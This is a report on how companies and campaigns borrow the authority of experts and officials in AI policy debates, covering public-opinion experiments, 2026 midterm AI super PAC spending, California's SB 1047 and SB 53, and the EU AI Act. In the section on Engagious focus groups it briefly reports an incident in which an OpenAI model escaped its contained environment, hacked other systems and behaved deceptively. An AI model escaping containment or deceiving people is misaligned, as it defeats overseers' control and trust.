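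The gap may exist partly because many of these researchers share an outlook. Birhane, Leach and Barakat all openly criticize the large technology companies, and they cite some of the same people. Their suspicion helps them notice things that a friendlier reader would miss, but if they all lean the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies. It would help if a team paired a critic of the industry with someone who thinks AI rules do more harm than good, since the codes they agreed on would be hard to dismiss. It would also help to publish how often the two agreed before they talked.

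### From speaker to lawmaker

No published study appears to follow a single statement from the person who made it, through a firm that spread it, to a lawmaker who acted on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how the ideas they describe reach policymakers, "whether through lobbying, media exposure, or other channels", and suggest interviewing the people involved.

Journalists and campaigners have come closer to showing influence in individual cases, such as the former security officials' letter of 2021. A trade group quoted that letter in support of a senator, but the senator was already worried about security, so even this case does not show that the letter changed the senator's view.

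A researcher could also work backwards, taking everything that members of a committee said about AI in a year and searching earlier letters, advertisements and testimony for the same wording. This would catch some copying, but also many phrases that everyone was using anyway. For example, the search would match Booker's mention of a genie with Dally's and show the senator as the source.

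## Do trusted messengers change what the public thinks about AI risk?

Nobody has traced a statement's influence through to a lawmaker's vote, but researchers have tested how messages affect the people who read them. A message can lead readers to pay more attention to AI, change their opinion of it, or vote differently. A reader of the chip maker's advertisement might start to worry about China without deciding that safety tests are a bad idea. Even a reader who decided that might still vote based on the cost of housing. Experiments measure opinion fairly well, but the best evidence on votes comes from the 2026 American midterm campaign, in which people with money in AI paid for advertising on both sides.

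### Stories about extinction

Two political scientists in Zurich tested whether stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments from February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each worked like this:

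1. Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups.
2. Three of the groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about present harms, and another's about benefits. The fourth group read nothing.
3. To keep the tone constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.
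4. Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. That is roughly the change if one reader in four raised their rating by a point and the others did not change theirs. Their rating of AI's ability to cause present harms did not fall, and in February it rose by 0.18 points. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, regardless of what they had read.

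One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses, so three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger June experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms slightly higher, by an amount that could easily be chance.

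This is good evidence that a person who starts to worry about extinction doesn't stop worrying about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a survey participant can give every danger a high score, while a committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention.

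### Does it matter who is speaking?

Hoes and Gilardi varied only the story, but Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied both the story and its source in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a study of 2,142 Americans. It tested views of AI's effect on the environment, a disputed topic but one far from catastrophic risk. Participants read that AI saves energy, that it uses as much energy as whole countries, or nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a news outlet reporting scientists' findings. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, and the table shows how far the other groups differed from that average.

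| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, while changing the messenger moved it by about two points at most. Out of many outcomes, the messenger had a significant effect only on how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. Views on policy moved less than beliefs. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 42 on the same kind of scale among people who had read no message, and was about eight points higher among those who had read a negative message from a scientist.

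This seems to conflict with the 1951 experiment, in which Oppenheimer's name persuaded students much better than *Pravda*'s. But the students distrusted *Pravda*, and neither of Brodeur and colleagues' messengers had anything to sell. The news outlet was also reporting scientists' findings. Readers may not care who is speaking. Or a scientist's authority may still persuade them when someone else repeats the finding, as a company that quotes experts would hope. Comparing a scientist with a company that sells AI would help to decide between these explanations, but Brodeur and colleagues didn't do that.

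An experiment in China did include AI companies as messengers. In April 2026, 635 adults looked at a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post appeared to come from scientists, a government, an AI company, the traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Zhang (2026) published the participants' answers and a description of the design in *Data for* in June, but no results. Because the experiment also varied the kind of risk, it had 12 groups of about 53 people each and could detect only fairly large differences between any two groups.

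Research on energy use can partly substitute for evidence on AI risk. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on how households choose their heating, which compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. Changing the messenger made no difference, though the framing of the message had a substantial effect.

Many scientists may persuade the public better than one. In two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for socially useful kinds of AI. This would give a firm a reason to collect signatures, as the organisers of the Oregon Petition did, since readers can't easily tell a consensus from a selected group of signatories.

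Executives who warn about their own products are a harder case, because they know the technology but also sell it. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

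Before the August groups met, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the three executives with this story and found that it was much more persuasive. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

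Focus groups are small, and Engagious rewrote other parts of the script at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the change the incident caused. The result still fits Brodeur and colleagues' finding that people respond more to the message than to the messenger. Engagious also noticed that participants supported six specific rules, such as a duty to report incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners who want those rules may not need to persuade anyone about extinction.

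In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion after testing messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

A longer and more personal encounter may have a larger effect than a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard raised its median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded from 50% to 70% after a talk and conversation about the danger. People who had known least about the subject tended to change their views most. But everyone there had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the speaker's standing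 from the effect of the arguments.

### Telling readers who paid

Critics of O'Brien's letter about antitrust assumed readers would have discounted it if they had known who was paying his firm. No published experiment on AI seems to have tested this assumption by telling only some readers about a speaker's funding.

In a well-known medical experiment of this kind, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012), 269 American doctors judged summaries of trials of invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health, or no one as the funder. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial, even when the trial was rigorous.

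Disclosing funding works on doctors, but it also led them to discount good evidence. The public could likewise discount an accurate warning from a scientist with a grant from Anthropic. However, most newspaper readers, unlike doctors, haven't learned to look for funding notes, so a line of small type under a general's photograph may have almost no effect.

### Whom people say they trust on AI

In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), one adult in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. People who knew little about AI were more likely to rely on the companies that make it. The institute campaigns for strict rules, so these answers suit it, but they also fit the way companies behave, since firms would have less need of professors if they could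 persuade well-informed people in their own name.

Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). The study measured a national panel's views of scientists' credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. Most of the difference came from one aspect of prudence. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's account of the study, Walter mentions public unease about AI's unintended consequences.

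Walter and colleagues also found that opinions of AI scientists were less political than opinions of climate scientists. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Nearly half (48.6%) thought AI very or extremely risky for society. A campaign for or against AI rules could therefore win support in both parties, but it would probably need different messengers for each, and both main campaigns organised themselves that way in 2026.

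### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. It started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). By October 2026 the group had raised more than $140 million (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

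Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) adds that an employee of the investor Ron Conway told the press that Conway regretted giving, and that the group reported no new donations between July and September.

Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs. Think Big advertises to Democratic voters and American Mission to Republican ones. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleges in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that the two hid who received their money by sending more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026).

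There is more direct evidence that a related nonprofit, Build American AI, tried to hire influencers. A marketing firm invited a WIRED reporter to take part, and several other video creators confirmed receiving similar offers (WIRED, 2026). A staffer said the organisers wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". One sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard", described the danger to the speaker's children and American jobs, and ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

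The retired officials who wrote to Congress made much the same argument about China, but they knew something about the country. Influencers who talk about make-up or parenting usually have no such expertise, and people follow and trust them because they seem familiar. The words "I just learned" would also make a paid message sound like something the speaker had come across by chance. WIRED points out that many influencers don't always disclose who funds their work. Its report shows what Build American AI was offering, but not how many people posted the script or whether it changed any follower's mind.

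### Public First

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic, according to Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat. The network, too, has an arm for each party, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Amodei personally gave the network's super PACs $1 million.

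*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The nonprofit still gave its three super PACs about $24 million. It may have used other donors' money, but it doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check. Even if it kept to the condition, a large gift for other purposes makes it easier to spend other donors' money on campaigns.

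In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to persuade Republicans and conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia (2026), *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That month, Engagious found that warnings from AI executives did not convince conservatives. Conservatives might well listen to a conservative neighbour or pastor about AI risk, but nobody has published a test of this.

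Anthropic has a stake in the rules that Public First campaigns for, just as Andreessen has in the rules that Leading the Future opposes. Voters would have had trouble working out either interest from the advertisements, because they carried names like Defending Our Values and Think Big.

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the two networks' advertisements often didn't mention AI, so voters might not have noticed that they had anything to do with it. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's two arms also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with advertisements that took opposite sides on Trump.

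These advertisements are a poor test of whether trusted messengers change opinions about AI risk, because a viewer who learns only whether a candidate supports Trump has heard nothing about AI. The networks were trying to choose who would write the rules, and they could do that without the public agreeing with them about what the rules should be.

### Where the money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua. Most of it went to primaries, in which each party's voters choose their candidate. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate.

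The man was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. These later figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's. Bores finished second. Leading the Future was probably not pleased with the winner, Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

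After that, both networks became cautious. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The group even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

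The table shows the results of some of the races that drew larger sums. The sums come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and some include money spent in primaries.

| Race | Network | Spending | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District (primary) | Leading the Future | $8.1 million against Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District (primary) | Public First | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
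| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked data-centre group | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
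| Florida 25th District | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Singer lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Neither side did well. Public First lost its most expensive race, as well as its races in Florida and Alabama, even though its message was more popular than Leading the Future's. The usual explanation, that voters disliked Leading the Future's message, doesn't account for these losses. Hashim and Irwin give a version of that explanation, saying that no amount of money could have overcome the public's wish for regulation.

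A super PAC can report a high success rate even after a bad year. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group whose methods the AI networks copied. Fairshake advertised that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The wins in safe seats raised its success rate but are not evidence that its advertisements worked.

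### Attention, opinion and votes

AI got attention in the campaign, but much of it was the kind that Leading the Future was trying to avoid. Graham's opponent in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis from Semafor that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. None of this shows that trusted messengers directed the public's attention, because people could notice data centres without a retired general or an AI safety researcher pointing them out.

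Americans were already "deeply skeptical" of AI in general, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). In September more than 75% had fears or concerns about its growth, according to a CNN poll cited in Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026). But a poll can't show what people would have thought if the networks had spent nothing. Finding that out would require comparing people who saw the advertisements with similar people who didn't.

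The evidence about votes is even weaker. Graham lost in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, and a Republican with no AI money might have lost by as much. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes Democratic victories partly to opposition to data centres, which is plausible, but voters had many other reasons to be angry with the party in power. The Manhattan race is no easier to interpret, because it drew more than $40 million of outside money and at least two of the candidates wanted AI rules.

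A network could measure its effect on votes by choosing at random which neighbourhoods in a district saw its advertisements, then comparing how those neighbourhoods voted with how the others did. Neither network seems to have published such a test. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right, but he was judging from public election news.

The money may also influence lawmakers without swaying any voters. White thinks Fairshake's power in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of it, and that it has less power now that they have seen it lose. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill knows that Bores sponsored one and faced $8 million of hostile advertising, but also that Public First spent nearly twice as much on his side.

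## Has borrowed authority changed AI laws?

Legislators worry about hostile advertising, but they also listen to people they respect. Companies that wanted weaker AI laws have quoted a Stanford professor, a former speaker of the House and a former head of the European Central Bank, and some of those laws were weakened or delayed. Nobody has shown that the quotations caused these changes. California's SB 1047 comes closest to showing it, but the governor had voiced much the same worry months before the professor did.

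### What proof would take

Suppose a senator votes against an AI safety bill and mentions the retired general from the chip maker's advertisement in a speech. To show that the advertisement changed the law, a researcher would need to establish that:

1. the general made the statement before the senator took a position;
2. the company's advertising brought it to the senator, who hadn't simply heard it from the general at dinner;
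3. the senator gave it as a reason, in a speech, a letter or a veto message;
4. the senator would otherwise have supported the bill, and the vote affected the result.

Documents often show who made an argument first and who repeated it, but they almost never show how the senator would have voted without hearing it. The most convincing case would be a senator who had publicly backed the bill, changed sides after the advertisement appeared, and gave the general's argument as the reason. A vote against the bill by a senator who has opposed every technology rule for ten years is not evidence of influence, however often the senator's speech mentions the general.

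### How a professor's article reached the governor

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon, and be able to shut down models under their control.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", attacked the bill in *Fortune* on 6 August 2024. *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (Li, 2024) argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models. Li also thought the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. She expected university research to suffer most, and offered to work with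 Wiener on better legislation.

The California Chamber of Commerce publicised Li's article the next day in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also publicly opposed it. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the eight members and Pelosi prominently cited Li's article. Pelosi described Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher".

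Companies and trade groups then quoted the politicians. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that Pelosi and the California delegation shared its concerns. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren and identified her as the senior Democrat on the House science committee. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, quoted the eight members in a joint letter with seven other organisations. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies ended their own request for a veto by quoting Pelosi, who had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". By then Newsom could have read Li's objections in *Fortune* and again in a letter from members of Congress, and seen business groups quote the members who had cited her.

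Neither *Fortune* nor the politicians mentioned that Li had founded an AI start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill. Martin Casado, a partner there, was a particularly forceful opponent, according to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024). Two weeks before the veto, he co-wrote *What's In a World?* (Casado and Wang, 2024), which announced the firm's investment in Li's company.

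*Fortune* should have told its readers about the company. But the investment is poor evidence that Li's opinion had been bought, because Geoffrey Hinton, another well-known backer of World Labs, supported the bill (Hemmadi (2024), in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs raises US$230M*). World Labs had raised $230 million in total, so it could not afford to spend $100 million on a single model very often, though it might have hoped to.

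Andreessen Horowitz was more open about its own interest, telling Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It also argued that the $100 million threshold wouldn't protect start-ups, since several of them had raised more than that. But the firm was confusing the money a company has with the cost of training one model. A start-up that raises $150 million also has to pay salaries and rent, and will probably train several models. The firm's argument about smaller companies that modify a large model was better, because the version of the bill it was answering set no cost threshold for some of those modifications.

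Li's article had a similar weakness. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, pointed out in a reply in *Fortune* that the bill required a shutdown only of models still under the developer's control, an exception written for open-source developers (Bengio (2024)). Marcus objected that Li hadn't told readers that the bill covered only mass casualties and comparable disasters, and required only reasonable safeguards. Li acknowledged that university models fell below the threshold, but she worried that they would cross it if universities ever got much more money.

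NetChoice made a bigger mistake with the only science it cited. To show that the dangers were "entirely theoretical", it quoted "independent academic research" that concluded that models like ChatGPT can't learn new skills by themselves and so pose no existential threat. Its footnote leads to a news item on ScienceDaily, not to the research. The quotation also has little bearing on the bill, which was largely about people who misuse a model, such as a terrorist who wants help with a weapon. That kind of misuse doesn't require the model to learn anything by itself.

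### The scientists on the other side

Equally famous people supported the bill. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, wrote to Newsom that SB 1047 was "the bare minimum for effective regulation". A month later, Hinton joined employees of the leading AI companies in another letter of support, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

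According to a note under Bengio's article, Wiener's office helped to arrange it. Wiener isn't a firm, so this isn't borrowed authority in this report's sense, but he did what a company does when it finds a sympathetic professor, though readers could at least learn of his office's role from the note. The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, also depended on a foundation with a strong interest in existential risk, as Fortune (2024) reported that July.

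The bill did not do well, despite its prestigious supporters. Bengio and Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, supported it. LeCun, who worked for Meta, opposed it.

### What Newsom wrote

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) named no outside expert, company or member of Congress. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have taken into account whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

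The Chamber of Commerce had made the argument about small models in writing three weeks earlier, complaining that cheaper and more efficient models could go "unchecked". The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources in the campaign for it, doubted that anyone really believed the argument. Newsom may have taken it from the Chamber, but he may equally have thought of it himself or heard it from his staff, since it is a fairly obvious objection to a rule based on size. The Chamber counted 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California and Newsom counted 32, so he didn't copy that figure from the Chamber.

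Newsom's wording also resembles that of the eight members of Congress. They had written that methods for managing AI's risks were "still in their infancy" (quoted in Roll Call, 2024), and he called AI "a technology still in its infancy", though people often say this about new technologies.

Newsom rejected several of the opponents' main arguments. OpenAI mainly argued that Washington should handle risks to national security. Newsom disagreed with those who said California had no role in managing those risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve, a view close to NetChoice's, and said the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

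The best evidence that Li didn't change Newsom's mind is a remark he made at a Berkeley symposium in May, more than two months before her article. He said that "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase a shiny object", California could end up in a perilous position. The Chamber, which was on Li's side, reminded him of the remark. Li may have made the veto easier to defend, and her name would be useful to any governor accused of siding with billionaires, but there is no sign that he would have signed the bill without her.

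### Other reasons for the veto

Ordinary lobbying may also explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten's sources point to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote and reportedly lobbied against the bill. Their account would explain a good deal if true, but they had just lost the fight over the bill and were looking for someone to blame.

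Newsom also had an economic reason to hesitate, because the industry pays a lot of tax in California. Public opinion gave him less reason to hesitate, since Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll with neutral wording that both sides had agreed on.

Pelosi may have had a political motive. Fortune (2024) noted in August that Wiener hoped to win her seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter. Nobody has shown that this affected her position on the bill.

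Lofgren is the clearest example of a lawmaker with her own opinions. She sent Wiener her objections on 7 August, the day after Li's article came out. In that letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she said that she rarely contacted the state legislature and had carefully reviewed the bill. She is unlikely to have done all this overnight because of an article in *Fortune*. Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the California Assembly that the science committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 with a major focus on AI's risks, and that their position rested largely on advice from its expert staff. They didn't mention Li, but they did say that the staff was in constant contact with academics, companies, venture capitalists and others, so the industry could have influenced Lofgren long before anyone quoted her.

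Lofgren and Eshoo also praised parts of the bill, including its whistleblower protections, and worried that large companies would use the rules to keep their power. OpenAI quoted Lofgren on innovation but left out that worry, although she may not have raised it with Wiener.

The strongest evidence of a company changing SB 1047 concerns Anthropic, which acted under its own name rather than through borrowed authority. In July it asked Wiener in writing for a list of amendments, and in August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that many of them had been adopted. The bill no longer created a new state division to oversee the largest models, and the attorney general lost most of the power to act before any harm had happened. KQED reports that Wiener said he had amended the bill to reflect advice from Anthropic, among others. After the changes, Anthropic cautiously endorsed the bill.

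### What survived in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li to help with new guardrails (Fortune, 2024). Her co-leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Critics of the veto saw this as putting an opponent of regulation in charge of it.

The group's final report, in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. But it recommended that developers be open about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check them, and that the state collect reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers. It used the history of tobacco and oil companies to show what can happen when an industry keeps its evidence to itself. Wiener built these ideas into SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

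| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those training models with very large computing power at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with very large computing power; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
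| Checks on customers renting very large computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

Companies got rid of most of what they had complained about. The new law, SB 53, has no shutdown rule, no checks on customers and no new standard for holding a developer responsible when somebody else misuses its model. But it does give large developers new legal duties, and business groups had opposed it too.

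Li, the Chamber and Newsom had all attacked choosing models by how much computing power or money went into them, but SB 53 still uses computing power. Either Newsom changed his mind during that year, or the threshold was never his main objection. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the explanations politicians give, though these are usually the only written evidence that an expert had any effect.

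Li's role in the report also doesn't fit the theory that she was speaking for her investors, because Andreessen Horowitz is unlikely to have asked for a report that gave Wiener the outline of his next bill. But she was only one of the report's three leaders, and other people wrote much of it.

### OpenAI, Mistral and the EU AI Act

In Europe, too, the best-documented influence came from companies lobbying in their own name. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act. In a 2022 paper, the company argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for risky purposes. A high-risk label would have brought strict duties. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. About a week later, he said in London that the company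 might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

OpenAI got something close to what it wanted on the label, and Altman's appeal to the Senate does look less generous beside the paper. But the two positions don't contradict each other. Someone can favour licences for future models that might be catastrophic and still think it silly to regulate a program that drafts emails as if it were a medical device. The European Parliament still gave models used for such everyday tasks a separate set of duties in June 2023.

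The closest European parallel to the retired general is Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. He then became an adviser to the French AI start-up Mistral, in which he owned shares, and publicly criticised the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. As a former minister, O had contacts in the French government. But President Macron badly wanted a French rival to OpenAI, so his government probably didn't need an outsider to explain Mistral's interests.

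The three countries lost the main argument. The final Act has binding rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, though its rules for open-source models are lighter.

### Draghi's report and the delays

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had asked for it. The report became the standard source for business groups to quote when they wanted the AI Act simplified or postponed.

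These groups had grounds for citing Draghi. He wrote that Europe's approach to technology companies hampers innovation, counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, and gave the AI Act's extra duties for very large models as an example of excessive caution. But the groups tended to leave out the rest of his argument. Draghi also wanted Europe to invest an additional €750 billion to €800 billion a year, partly through joint public borrowing, and to merge its 27 national markets into one. Many of his complaints about digital rules were that national authorities apply the same law differently. A company that quotes only the number of regulators gives the impression that he mainly wanted fewer rules.

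In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would have covered both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

Draghi himself asked for less. In a speech that September, he said the Act's first rules had caused no major complications, but that the next stage, on high-risk systems, should wait until people better understood its drawbacks. Two months later the Commission proposed postponing that stage, until December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others.

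Draghi, a trusted figure, suggested a pause in a speech after companies had spent a year amplifying his earlier report, and the Commission did what he suggested. But other causes could explain the delay. The Commission's official reason was that the technical standards were late, which left companies without instructions for complying. Several governments had asked for a pause before Draghi did, and the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules during a trade dispute. Von der Leyen had also chosen Draghi to write his report, so it may reflect what she already wanted to do. The companies had failed in July, when they could cite his report but he had not yet given his speech, which suggests that quoting him was not enough.

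### The attempt to override state laws

American companies have had less success in Washington. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that it would be very hard to comply with 50 different sets of AI rules. Later that month the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and David Sacks at the White House supported the block, and its supporters again cited competition with China.

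The House vote is weak evidence that anyone influenced what members thought about AI. The bill was more than a thousand pages long and mostly about taxes and spending, and it passed by a single vote. Experts can't have persuaded Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene to support the AI clause, because she said after voting for the bill that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have opposed the bill if she had.

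Opponents of the clause also had officials on their side. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. These officials had an interest too, since Congress wanted to take power away from their states. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a shorter ban and then abandoned the compromise. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

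The vote was a clear defeat for the industry. Many supporters of the industry's position voted with the majority once they knew they had lost, so the result doesn't show that 99 senators disbelieved the argument about China. Local interests explain much of the result. A senator could side with country singers at home without doubting a former intelligence chief's worries.

An attempt to put the ban into the yearly defence bill also failed that December. In an executive order, President Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. In the same order, he assigned Sacks and the technology adviser Michael Kratsios to draft a national law for Congress. Companies no longer needed to quote a trusted official here, because one who agreed with them was writing the proposal. Sacks had opposed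 rules like the states' before he joined the government, so his appointment probably explains the order better than any advertisement does.

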